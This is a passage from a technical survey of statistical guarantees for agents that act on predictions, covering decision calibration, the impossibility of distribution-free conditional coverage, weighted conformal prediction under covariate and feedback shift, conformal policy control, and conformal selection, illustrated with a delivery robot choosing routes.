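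The number of features stops mattering if the agent chooses less abruptly. Tang and colleagues let it take each action with a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \hat\ell}$, where $\hat\ell$ is the action's predicted loss, so that a small change in a prediction has only a small effect on the choice. Their algorithm then needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples, compared with $1/\varepsilon^6$ for an adaptation of Zhao and colleagues' method. The cost still grows polynomially with the number of actions $K$. The agent also gives up some performance, because its predicted loss can exceed the lowest available one by up to

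$$\frac{\ln K + 1}{\beta}.$$

For ten actions and $\beta = 100$, that is 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving it requires doubling $\beta$, which raises Tang and colleagues' bound on the samples for each check 16-fold, because the bound grows with $\beta^4$.

For yes-or-no outcomes, some guarantees don't depend on the number of actions. In 2024, Hu and Wu defined the calibration decision loss (CDL) of a predictor as the largest swap regret it could cause in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1. If the CDL is 0.02, an agent that trusts the predictions could gain at most 0.02 on average by swapping actions.

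No sample is large enough to estimate the CDL reliably. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* with a perfectly calibrated predictor whose predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No two predictions in a sample are equal, so a swap rule can replace each one with the outcome that followed it. For an agent whose action is to report a probability, this rule appears to gain at least 1/9 in any sample, although the true CDL is zero.

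Their solution is for the agent to round predictions before acting. The new measure, soft-binned CDL, rounds each prediction up or down at random to a multiple of $1/m$, with odds that preserve its average. It sets $m$ so that the rounding error and the measured calibration error are about equal. If the measure is at most $\alpha$, an agent that acts on predictions rounded in this way has a swap regret of at most $4\alpha$, however many actions it has. The table compares this measure with older ones, for a calibrated predictor and $T$ samples:

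| Measure | Swaps it covers | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | All | Does not shrink |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | All | $T^{-1/4}$ |
| Binned calibration error | All | $T^{-1/3}$ |
| Cutoff calibration error | Only those that preserve the order of predictions | $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Soft-binned CDL | All | $T^{-1/2} \log T$ |

Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that no measure covering all swaps can do better than $T^{-1/2}$, so only the logarithm could be improved. The logarithm is large enough that, if the constants in the bounds were equal, soft-binned CDL would have a smaller bound than the binned calibration error only above about 24 million samples.

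Their experiments with 1,000 samples are more encouraging. Estimates of soft-binned CDL varied least in most settings. In one setting, their standard deviation was 0.003, compared with 0.011 for the binned calibration error, though part of the difference arises because soft-binned CDL is on a smaller scale. The researchers also tested a predictor with its probabilities reversed, so that high predictions meant low risk. For this predictor, the cutoff error no longer tracked swap regret, soft-binned CDL tracked it moderately well, and the binned calibration error tracked it closely.

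### Outcomes the agent never sees

All these methods assume that the outcome becomes known whatever the agent does, and that the loss is a known function of the outcome and the action. The first assumption holds for what the camera on the canal path records, but not for collisions, because the robot can learn whether it would have hit a pedestrian there only by taking that path.

The robot can still check its estimate of its own expected harm by comparing predicted and actual harm on the routes it takes. But once a patch changes its choices, it has no outcomes for the new routes. It also can't verify that swapping one action for another would not help, since that depends on actions it didn't take. Inverse probability weighting can estimate the missing outcomes using data from an older policy that sometimes took those actions, but the estimates have high variance. Otherwise the robot has to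 test each patched version on the street, which may cause collisions.

The guarantee also covers only the loss functions, selection rules and distribution of situations used for calibration. If the owner lowers the harm limit from 2% to 1%, or lets the robot compare 100 routes instead of four, the robot's choices form new groups in which the predictions may be biased. Checking those groups requires new cases, because the old ones were already used to make the patches. Predict-then-act can adjust when the robot's situations change, but only after the robot has acted on some biased predictions and observed the results.

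## What can no distribution-free method promise about an optimized choice?

Decision calibration needs new data whenever the owner changes the harm limit or the number of routes the robot compares. A guarantee that held separately in every situation would avoid this. If prediction sets missed the outcome at most 1% of the time for each combination of route, hour and weather, the robot could choose by any rule that used those features and ignored the calibration data, and the error rate would stay at 1% or less. Ordinary conformal prediction works for any distribution, but it guarantees only marginal coverage, which is an average over situations. No method can give a useful guarantee of conditional coverage, which holds in each situation, for every distribution.

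### The impossibility theorem

Let $C(x)$ be a prediction set computed from $m$ calibration cases. Distribution-free conditional coverage requires

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every distribution and almost every } x,$$

where "almost every" allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that any method with this property gives useless sets wherever situations never recur exactly. If the outcome is a number, such as a delivery time, the expected length of the set is infinite. If the outcome is one of a few labels, then at almost every such $x$

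$$\mathbb{P}\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every label } y,$$

where the probability is over the calibration data.

Suppose the robot takes a route only if the set excludes "collision". With $\alpha = 1\%$, the set for a given situation can exclude that label at most 1% of the time, even if the route is perfectly safe. A method could reach that 1% by ignoring the data and returning every label 99% of the time and the empty set 1% of the time.

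The theorem does not apply to situations that recur. If the robot recorded only which of four routes it took, the owner could run conformal prediction separately on each route. But a situation that includes the exact temperature and a camera image practically never occurs twice.

### Why the data cannot help

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives the shortest proof. Suppose the canal path is safe in some situation $x_0$ that has probability zero of recurring exactly, and suppose a second world is identical except that the robot always hits someone in $x_0$. The calibration data almost surely don't include $x_0$, so they have the same distribution in both worlds. In the second world, a valid method must include "collision" in its prediction set at $x_0$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. It must therefore include "collision"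 there just as often in the first world.

In hypothesis-testing terms, leaving an outcome out of the set means rejecting the hypothesis that it comes next. Tibshirani and colleagues show that every valid test is then as weak as one that rejects at random with probability $\alpha$. For numerical outcomes, the outcome at $x_0$ in the second world is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of length $L$. The set's average length must then be at least $(1-\alpha)L$, and $L$ can be arbitrarily large.

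This proof assumes coverage at every $x$. Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, assume it only at almost every $x$, so they change the outcomes in a small region instead of at one point. If the region has a probability of one in a million, 2,000 calibration trips have only a 0.2% chance of including one from it. With $\alpha = 1\%$, the method must therefore include "collision" there at least 98.8% of the time in the original world too. This figure approaches 99% as the region shrinks.

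A similar obstacle affects estimates of the average outcome in a single situation. *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) cites a proof by Medarametla and Candès that no distribution-free confidence interval for a conditional median shrinks to zero width as the data grow. Lee and Ren cite related results for conditional means in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025). The true harm $h(x,a)$ of an action is a conditional mean.

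### Requiring coverage only for large groups

Perhaps single situations are too much to ask. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, require coverage only for groups that make up at least a share $\delta$ of all cases:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X \in G\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{whenever } \mathbb{P}(X \in G) \ge \delta.$$

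One way to achieve this is to run the ordinary method at the stricter error level $\alpha\delta$. The misses within a group are part of all misses, so

$$\delta\,\mathbb{P}(\text{miss} \mid X \in G) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(\text{miss}) \;\le\; \alpha\delta,$$

and dividing by $\delta$ gives the result.

This can require much more data and produce a much wider range. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\delta = 1\%$, the error level is 0.05%. Split conformal prediction then needs at least 1,999 calibration trips to give a finite range, and with 2,000 trips the threshold is the largest error among them. If the errors are normally distributed, the range is about 1.8 times as wide as an ordinary 95% range. It is ten times as wide as that range if the chance of an error larger than $x$ falls only as $1/x^2$.

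Barber and colleagues' main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better. Let $L(1-\varepsilon)$ be the shortest average length that sets with marginal coverage $1-\varepsilon$ could have if one knew the distribution. If no situation recurs exactly, the expected length of the sets is at least

$$\inf_{0 \le c \le 1}\; \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\; L(1 - c\,\alpha\delta).$$

At $c=1$, this is the length for the stricter error level $\alpha\delta$. Smaller values of $c$ correspond to methods that sometimes deliberately return an empty set, which is of little use to anyone who has to choose an action.

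The bound is severe because the groups can have any shape. Since no two cases have the same features, a group can consist of exactly the cases whose outcomes turned out to be extreme. Barber and colleagues prove that a method valid for all large groups must also cover the most extreme share $\delta$ of outcomes with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

### What selection can cost

Two short derivations from standard probability connect these results to optimization. Suppose an agent compares $n$ candidates, each drawn from the base distribution, and each prediction set misses with a probability of at most $\alpha$. Let $M_i$ be the event that the set for candidate $i$ misses. Whatever rule picks the candidate $i^*$,

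$$\mathbb{P}(M_{i^*}) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(M_1 \cup \dots \cup M_n) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{P}(M_i) \;\le\; n\alpha.$$

This is the union bound, which also lies behind Ma and Zhao's guarantee for screened designs. It doesn't require the misses to be independent, and it holds even if the selection rule uses the calibration data. For $\alpha = 1\%$ it gives:

| Candidates | Upper bound on the chosen candidate's error | Error if misses are independent and the agent picks one whenever it can | Error level per candidate that guarantees 1% after selection | Calibration cases needed for a finite set |
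|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 99 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 999 |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% | 0.01% | 9,999 |

The agent doesn't have to look for misses to select them. In the earlier example of actions rated at 1% harm, its miss rate reached 63% just from maximizing its goal score. If every set of 100 candidates contained exactly one miss, the miss rate could reach 100%.

The second derivation replaces the number of candidates with the likelihood ratio. If a new policy $\pi$ makes no case more than $B$ times as likely as it was under the base policy $\pi_0$, each miss counts at most $B$ times in the earlier likelihood-ratio identity, so

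$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{miss}) \;\le\; B\,\mathbb{P}_{\pi_0}(\text{miss}) \;\le\; B\alpha.$$

Taking the best of $n$ independent candidates makes any given case at most $n$ times as likely, so this bound is again $n\alpha$. An agent that acts only on a group containing a fraction $\delta$ of all cases meets those cases $1/\delta$ times as often. Barber and colleagues' reduction to the level $\alpha\delta$ is therefore the same bound with $B = 1/\delta$.

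Conversely, suppose a method kept the error rate at $\alpha$ however an agent reweighted the cases, as long as no weight exceeded $B$. It would then also keep the error rate at $\alpha$ within every group that makes up at least $1/B$ of the cases. By Barber and colleagues' theorem, its sets would have to be about as wide as those of the ordinary method at level $\alpha/B$. So an owner who knows only the cap $B$ on the agent's weights can do essentially no better than run the ordinary method at level $\alpha/B$. Without a cap, the requirement becomes conditional coverage again, and no useful method exists.

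### Groups and shifts named in advance

Error guarantees for each group are easier to achieve if the owner can list the relevant groups before calibration. The simplest method is to calibrate each group separately. Vovk demonstrated this with a spam filter, using 999 calibration messages and a target error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction missed the true label for 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam. With a separate threshold for each label, the rates were 5.1% and 5.2%.

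The same method could ensure that at most 5% of harmful routes pass a safety check. But as with the earlier 2% harm limit, an agent that compares ten harmful routes has up to a 40% chance of finding at least one that passes, if the errors are independent.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, extend the idea to overlapping groups and to other changes in the distribution. They start from the fact that exact conditional coverage is equivalent to

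$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } f.$$

A non-negative $f$ acts as a weight that makes some situations more common. Requiring the equation only for constant $f$ gives marginal coverage, and requiring it for a chosen family of functions gives a guarantee between marginal and full conditional coverage.

For the robot, the family might contain all functions of the form

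$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{night}(x) + \beta_2\,\text{rain}(x),$$

where $\text{night}(x)$ and $\text{rain}(x)$ are 1 or 0. The function $1 + \text{night}(x)$, for example, doubles the weight of night trips. Ordinary split conformal prediction compares every score with one threshold, but here the threshold is itself a function from this family. The method works as follows:

1. Take a possible outcome for the new trip and compute its score.
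2. Add this score to the $m$ calibration scores and fit the threshold function to all of them by quantile regression. This charges $1-\alpha$ for each unit by which a score exceeds the threshold and $\alpha$ for each unit by which it falls short.
3. Include the outcome in the prediction set if its score is no higher than the fitted threshold for the new trip.
4. Repeat for every other possible outcome. (Gibbs and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for this.)

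When the fit is optimal, a small change to the threshold in the direction of any $f$ in the family no longer reduces the loss. Setting that derivative to zero gives, if no score lies exactly on the threshold $g$,

$$\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} f(X_i)\big(\mathbf{1}\{S_i \le g(X_i)\} - (1-\alpha)\big) = 0.$$

The weighted share of covered cases is therefore correct for every $f$ in the family. The new trip is exchangeable with the others, so its expected coverage is correct too. Scores on the threshold can only raise coverage, so coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ under every non-negative weighting in the family. This holds for any distribution and any number of calibration cases.

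A larger family makes the sets more cautious. With $d$ groups and continuously distributed scores, coverage in a group $G$ exceeds the target by at most

$$\frac{d}{(m+1)\,\mathbb{P}(X \in G)}.$$

For a group that makes up 10% of trips, with 1,999 calibration trips and a 90% target, coverage is between 90% and 92% when the family has four groups. With 20 or more groups, the upper limit on coverage is 100%. If the family has more than $m$ independent features, the fitted threshold can pass through every score, and the set then includes every outcome.

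For richer families, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the threshold function smooth. Coverage can then miss the target, but the method estimates by how much. In a simulation with two shifts toward narrow ranges of the input, the estimated coverage closely matched the actual coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes this kind of weighted condition as a partial way around the impossibility result.

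Barber and colleagues ask how large a family of groups can be before it becomes as hard to cover as all groups. They measure its size by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way. For balls in a space with $k$ features, it is $k+1$. Their method uses the widest range that any large group containing the new case requires. Its ranges are nearly as narrow as its design allows if the VC dimension is far below $\delta m/\log^2 m$. For families such as balls, the lower bound for arbitrary groups applies again once the VC dimension reaches $2m+2$, at least if coverage must hold for all exchangeable data.

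These results are hard to use when an optimizer chooses the actions. The owner has to specify the family of shifts before calibration, and the guarantee assumes that the actual shift doesn't depend on the calibration data. The owner can easily list shifts such as night and rain, but a search that follows the predictor's errors tends to reach situations that nobody has described. If the policy's action probabilities are known, however, the likelihood ratio can serve as the weight.

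### Covering most regions instead of all

Lee and Ren allow a much wider choice of weight functions, but guarantee coverage only for most of them. They draw $f$ at random, for example as a neighborhood around a random situation, and define $\bar\alpha(f)$ as the miss rate under that weighting. The target is

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_f\big[\bar\alpha(f)^k\big]\Big)^{1/k} \le \alpha.$$

For $k=1$ this limits only the average miss rate over the drawn functions. Larger values of $k$ penalize high miss rates more, and as $k$ grows the condition approaches a limit on every function in the family. It follows from Markov's inequality that

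$$\mathbb{P}\big(\bar\alpha(f) \ge \varepsilon\big) \le (\alpha/\varepsilon)^k.$$

With $\alpha = 10\%$, the chance that a random neighborhood has a miss rate of 20% or more is at most 25% for $k=2$ and 12.5% for $k=3$.

Estimating the square of a miss rate requires two independent outcomes from the same exact situation, but ordinary data contain only one. Lee and Ren therefore draw a random neighborhood for each pair of calibration cases and check whether both cases fall inside it and both are misses. This requires a lot of data. If each neighborhood contains a tenth of all trips, only one pair in 100 falls inside. By their formula, the set for $\alpha = 10\%$ and $k=2$ is then finite only with at least about 20,000 calibration trips.

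The guarantee is useful when the next case comes from a typical neighborhood. But an agent that searches for high predicted value may end up in one of the 25% of neighborhoods where the guarantee allows a miss rate above 20%.

### Assumptions that make pointwise guarantees possible

Conditional coverage becomes possible if one gives up the demand that it hold for every distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues use the most familiar case, linear regression with normal noise of constant size. The textbook prediction interval is

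$$x^\top\hat\beta \;\pm\; t\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1 + x^\top(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X})^{-1}x},$$

where the rows of $\mathbf{X}$ are the features of the past cases, $\hat\sigma$ estimates the noise and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the model is right, this interval has exactly the stated coverage at every $x$, including points far outside the data, because the square root grows with distance.

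If the model is wrong, the interval can be badly misleading. In the earlier superconductor example, the search ended at a material with a predicted score of 8.2 and a true score of −55.5. The 95% interval there would be about four times as wide as at the starting point, but would still run only from about 7 to 9, because it accounts for error in the slope but not for the curve that the linear model left out.

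Lei and Wasserman instead divide the space of situations into small bins and calibrate within each one, which gives valid coverage for every bin without any assumptions. If the distribution of outcomes also changes gradually from one situation to the next, and some further regularity conditions hold, coverage at each point approaches the target as the data grow and the bins shrink.

The approach converges slowly when situations have many features. For one standard degree of smoothness, the difference between the method's sets and the ideal ones shrinks roughly as $m^{-1/(k+3)}$ with $k$ features, and Lei and Wasserman prove that no method can improve on this rate. Halving the difference takes about 16 times as much data with one feature and about 8,000 times as much with ten. The proof also assumes that the data are reasonably dense everywhere, and an optimizer tends to violate this assumption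 by moving to regions with few data.

More recent methods rely on similar conditions. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) divides the error in conditional coverage into three parts: errors in the learned score, the randomness of a finite calibration set, and the mismatch between scores in the current situation and those used to set the threshold. Giving more weight to similar past cases reduces the mismatch but also lowers the effective sample size, which increases the randomness. If the agent's choice is unlike anything in the data, there are no similar cases to weight.

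## Which conformal guarantees survive when the agent picks the test point?

The impossibility theorem rules out a useful guarantee that holds in every situation, but the delivery robot's owner can ask for the weaker guarantee of a low average error rate over the routes a new policy will take. The owner knows how likely the policy is to take each route, and conformal methods can use these probabilities to correct for the agent's choices.

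Split conformal prediction works because the new trip is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration trips. An optimizer breaks this by taking some routes more often than before, so the new trip comes from a different distribution. It also breaks this if the calibration trips helped train the policy, because the new trip then depends on them. For example, if a few lucky trips made the canal path look fast, the robot will take that path, and the same trips will help set the threshold for it.

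### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues solved the problem of a different input distribution in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given input does not. For the robot, the input $x$ includes the route.

Let $w(x)$ be the likelihood ratio between the new and old distributions of inputs. If someone sees the $n+1$ trips as shuffled cards, the probability that card $i$ is the new trip is no longer $1/(n+1)$ but

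$$\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n+1} w(x_j)},$$

because the probability of each order contains the factor $w$ only for the trip that comes last. The method therefore sorts the calibration errors and adds up these shares until they reach $1-\alpha$. The new trip's error is still unknown, so its share counts as an infinitely large error.

Here is an invented example with five calibration trips and $\alpha = 20\%$. The last three columns show the running total of the shares for three possible new trips:

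| Error (minutes) | Ratio $w$ | New trip's ratio 0.25 | New trip's ratio 1 | New trip's ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 17% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 50% | 43% | 40% |
| 3 | 1 | 70% | 61% | 56% |
| 4 | 1 | 90% | 78% | 72% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 95% | 83% | 76% |
| Threshold | | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | Infinite |

When the new trip's ratio is 1.5, the calibration trips have 76% of the weight, so the total never reaches 80% and the range includes every possible time. This happens whenever the new trip's share exceeds $\alpha$. With 99 calibration trips, an average ratio of 1 and $\alpha = 10\%$, it happens when the new trip's ratio is above 11. The canal path's ratio is 10, just under that limit, because the new policy takes it ten times as often as the dispatcher did.

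Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of airfoils, with a target of 90%. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of the test outcomes. When the researchers resampled the test cases to favor certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%, and weighting with the true ratios raised it to 90.8%. Coverage varied more from one split of the data to another, because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, which is roughly

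$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

If the new policy takes the canal path on 50% of trips instead of 5%, 99 calibration trips are worth about 19.

The researchers also estimated the ratios by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones, and coverage was 91.0%, but these data had only five features. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that correct coverage requires the exact ratio or a very good estimate of it, which is hard to get in high dimensions. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) cites a bound by Lei and Candès that limits the loss of coverage to half the average error in the ratio. An average error of 0.2 could therefore lower coverage by up to 10 percentage points.

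### When the data determine the design

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) address the dependence between the test point and the training data in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. When an engineer uses a surrogate model to design a protein, the distribution of designs depends on the training data, but the relationship between a protein and its brightness stays the same. They call this feedback covariate shift.

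Their weights come from imagining a swap. To weight protein $i$, the method supposes that protein $i$ was the design and that the new protein, with a candidate brightness $y$, was in the training set instead. Call this altered training set $D_i$. The weight is then

$$w_i \propto \frac{\tilde p_{D_i}(X_i)}{p(X_i)},$$

where $\tilde p_{D_i}$ is the distribution of designs that the engineer would have obtained from $D_i$, and $p$ is the distribution of training proteins. The resulting set covers the true brightness with probability at least $1-\alpha$, for any model and any number of training proteins.

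Computing this directly for one design, with 96 training proteins and 111 candidate values of brightness, requires training over 10,000 models. For ridge regression, 97 are enough, because the predictions are linear in $y$. Another solution is to train the model on one part of the data and calibrate on the other. The design then doesn't depend on the calibration part, so the ordinary weighted method works.

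Fannjiang and colleagues used a dataset with the measured brightness of all $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ combinations of two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. They trained on a random sample and drew designs with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\hat f(x)}$, where $\hat f$ is the predicted brightness and a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimization. If the predictions span the same range as the measurements of blue light, from 0.09 to 1.61, the design with the highest prediction is about 21 times as likely to be drawn as the one with the lowest at $\lambda = 2$, and about 9,000 times as likely at $\lambda = 6$.

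The weighted methods need some randomness in the agent's choices. If an engineer always chose the sequence with the highest prediction, that sequence would have a ratio of 8,192 and all others a ratio of zero. Unless the calibration set included that sequence, the design would have all the weight and its prediction set would be infinite, so the engineer would get no useful guarantee.

### Many rounds

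A learning agent repeats this loop, so each case can depend on all the earlier ones. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the weights to this setting. The weight of a case is the total probability of the orderings of the cases in which it comes last, divided by the total probability of all orderings.

Suppose the cards show one canal trip and one park trip. The robot's first policy takes the canal with probability 20% and the park with probability 80%. After this park trip, it would take the canal with probability 60%. After this canal trip, it would take the park with probability 30%. The order "park, canal" then has probability $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, and the order "canal, park" has probability $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. The canal trip therefore gets $0.48 / (0.48 + 0.06) \approx 89\%$ of the weight. Twenty trips have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders,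 so agents with longer histories need to approximate the weights.

### Describing a policy or choosing one

All these methods describe the uncertainty of a policy fixed in advance. Fannjiang and colleagues also recommend using their sets to choose a value of $\lambda$ that balances high predictions against uncertainty. Prinster and colleagues, who include Fannjiang, later pointed out that choosing a policy this way voids the guarantee, because the policy then depends on the calibration data in a way the weights don't account for.

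With enough candidate policies, an unsafe one is likely to pass by chance, just as a risky route could pass the robot's 2% limit. Weights that are correct for each policy separately don't prevent this.

Conformal risk control, a 2024 method by Anastasios Angelopoulos and others, does choose a setting from the data. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on case $i$, between 0 and $B$, where a larger $\lambda$ now means more caution. The method takes the smallest $\lambda$ for which

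$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra $B$ allows for the worst possible loss on the next case. With $B=1$, this is the count Feng and colleagues used to set a harm threshold for phones. The expected loss on the next case is then at most $\alpha$ if the cases are exchangeable and more caution never increases the loss on any case.

A policy may not meet that last condition, because shifting probability from one route to another can raise the risk and then lower it again. Prinster and colleagues therefore search from the most cautious setting toward the most aggressive and stop at the first failure. This prevents the agent from picking an aggressive setting that looks safe only by chance after more cautious ones have failed. However, they construct three loss functions for which the rule's expected loss is 1.5 times the limit, so their guarantee also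 needs a stability condition.

### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues apply this search to policies. They start from a safe policy $\pi_0$, such as the dispatcher's habits, and an optimized policy $\pi_t$, and cap the likelihood ratio between them at $\beta$:

$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_t(a \mid x),\; \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\big).$$

A very small $\beta$ gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimized policy. Quantilizers limit deviation from a trusted policy in a related way, by choosing at random from the top fraction of its actions.

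In the canal example, suppose the collision risk is 6.5% on the canal and 0.5% elsewhere. The cap then has these effects:

| Cap $\beta$ | Trips along the canal | True collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 17% | 1.5% |
| 3.3 | 25% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 33% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 3.5% |

The owner doesn't know the last column and has to estimate it from the dispatcher's trips. The algorithm works as follows:

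1. Start with the smallest cap.
2. Compute the normalized weight $\tilde w_i$ of each calibration trip under the capped policy, and the largest weight $\tilde w_{\max}$ that the next trip could have.
3. Check whether $\sum_i \tilde w_i \ell_i + \tilde w_{\max} B \le \alpha$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on trip $i$.
4. If so, raise the cap and repeat. If not, stop and use the last cap that passed.

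With 2,000 calibration trips and a cap of 3.3, the allowance for the next trip adds about 0.24 percentage points to the estimated risk, so the search would usually stop at a slightly lower cap.

To act, the agent can draw an action from the safe policy and accept it with probability $\min\big(1, \pi_t/(\beta\pi_0)\big)$, drawing again after each rejection. It can change its risk limit without retraining either policy.

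The guarantee for the chosen cap $\hat\beta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_t] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ bounds the average relative change in $\hat\beta$ when one calibration case replaces another. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The safe policy's true risk is at most $\alpha$.
- Every loss is between 0 and $B$.
- Any action that one of the policies can take, the others can take too.
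- The safe policy passes the check in step 3 on the calibration data.
- The weights are exact.
- The distribution of situations stays the same.

The extra term matters a lot for strict limits. With $\alpha = 2\%$ and $B = 1$, an $\epsilon$ of 1% raises the bound to almost 3%. An owner who wants a bound near 2% needs the choice of cap to be very stable, which usually requires plenty of calibration data.

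In practice the weights are also approximate. Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest possible weight from a sample of actions. Their theorem doesn't cover the error from these approximations.

### The experiments

Their medical experiment tests the search rule without changing a policy. GPT-3.5 had answered medical questions, GPT-4o had split the answers into claims, and the rule chose a confidence threshold below which to delete claims. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false, which can rise or fall as the threshold increases. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, this share was at or below every target. The rule kept at least as many true claims as the other methods, and often many more.

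In the active learning experiment, a model repeatedly chose which cases to learn from in three datasets, about robot arms, airfoils and health care. It favored cases where its predictions were uncertain, many of which the researchers had made infeasible. Policy control kept the rate of infeasible choices at the 20% target while the model's test error fell, sometimes to a lower level than without control.

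The third task was a synthetic version of biological sequence design. A small language model (14 million parameters) proposed sequences of 32 symbols, some of which broke hidden feasibility rules. The researchers retrained it on the results after each round. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. Policy control limited this share while the sequences still improved. With limits above 60%, the controlled model did slightly better than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer tests on infeasible sequences. This is encouraging for laboratories that can tolerate many failed designs, but it does not show that control improves performance under a 2% limit on collisions.

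### A guarantee for the policy in use

Conformal policy control bounds the average risk over all the calibration sets the owner might have collected. That average could be 2% even if there were a 10% chance of deploying a policy that causes harm 20% of the time, as long as the policy deployed in all other cases were harmless. The owner has only one calibration set and may want a limit on risk that holds for it with high probability.

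For a fixed covariate shift, Pournaderi gives such a guarantee for finite samples by running the weighted method at a stricter level. If no ratio exceeds 4, one version of the bound needs at least 1,100 calibration cases to certify a 5% error rate with 95% confidence. A sharper version depends on the average ratio among the most affected cases instead of the largest ratio. In Pournaderi's example, a group makes up 0.05% of the training data and 1% of the new cases. The largest ratio is 21, but the effective size of the calibration set shrinks only by a factor of about 5.

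Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, study agents that choose a new policy in every round. Let $R(\lambda)$ be the true risk of candidate policy $\lambda$ and $\hat R(\lambda)$ its estimate. They consider the largest underestimate among all the candidates,

$$T = \max_\lambda \big(R(\lambda) - \hat R(\lambda)\big),$$

and let $q$ be a value that $T$ exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. The agent may use only candidates with $\hat R(\lambda) + q \le \alpha$, and returns to a known safe policy if there are none. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that passes is within the limit. The agent can then pick the one with the highest predicted reward, because the bound holds for all of them at once.

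Because $q$ is unknown, the method estimates it by simulation. It multiplies each case's contribution to the estimation error by a random normal number, sums the results for each candidate, and records the largest sum. It repeats this many times and uses the $1-\delta$ quantile of the recorded values as its estimate of $q$. Using the same random numbers for all candidates accounts for the errors they share, which makes the method less conservative than testing each candidate separately at a much stricter level.

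The resulting guarantee is asymptotic. As the number of rounds grows, the probability of exceeding the limit in a given round becomes at most $\delta$, but the theorem gives no bound for any particular number of rounds. It assumes a fixed, finite number of candidates and requires every policy to give every action at least some minimum probability. The policies must also converge to a single reference policy, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that keeps changing its behavior substantially.

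Guo and colleagues approximate the weights with the Sinkhorn algorithm. They make a table of the probability that each policy gives to each recorded action, then rescale the rows and columns until each one adds up to 1. The last row gives the weights. They report that the approximation error is small in their tests. But the table keeps the past policies fixed, although the agent would have learned different policies if the events had happened in a different order. The approximation therefore leaves out part of the feedback that the exact weights include.

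They tested the method on breast cancer diagnosis, stock picking and safety questions for a language model. The method had the lowest risk of those compared and met its limits about as often as intended. Only the first two tasks involved feedback, because the language model went through a fixed series of versions. On the medical claims from the earlier experiment, the search rule of Prinster and colleagues controlled the average but did not meet the limit reliably enough on individual splits.

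### Coverage for selected candidates

Other methods start from a pool of candidates and account for the selection rule directly. In 2022, Jin and Candès proposed conformal selection for problems such as drug discovery. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected candidates that are bad.

Suppose a laboratory has 999 tested molecules for calibration and 200 untested ones. For each untested molecule, it counts the inactive calibration molecules with predictions at least as high. If the count is $k$, the molecule's p-value is $(k+1)/1000$. To keep the false discovery rate at 10%, the laboratory ranks the untested molecules by prediction and selects the top $r$, where $r$ is the largest number for which the $r$th molecule's p-value is at most $0.1 \times r/200$. For example, it can select 20 molecules if at most 9 inactive calibration molecules score at least as high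 as the 20th. At a rate of 9 in 999, about 2 of the 200 untested molecules would be inactive and score that high, which is a tenth of the 20 selected.

*Confidence on the Focal* instead gives each selected candidate a prediction set with selection-conditional coverage. The method swaps the candidate with each calibration case in turn and keeps only the cases that the selection rule would then have chosen. It calculates the threshold from those cases.

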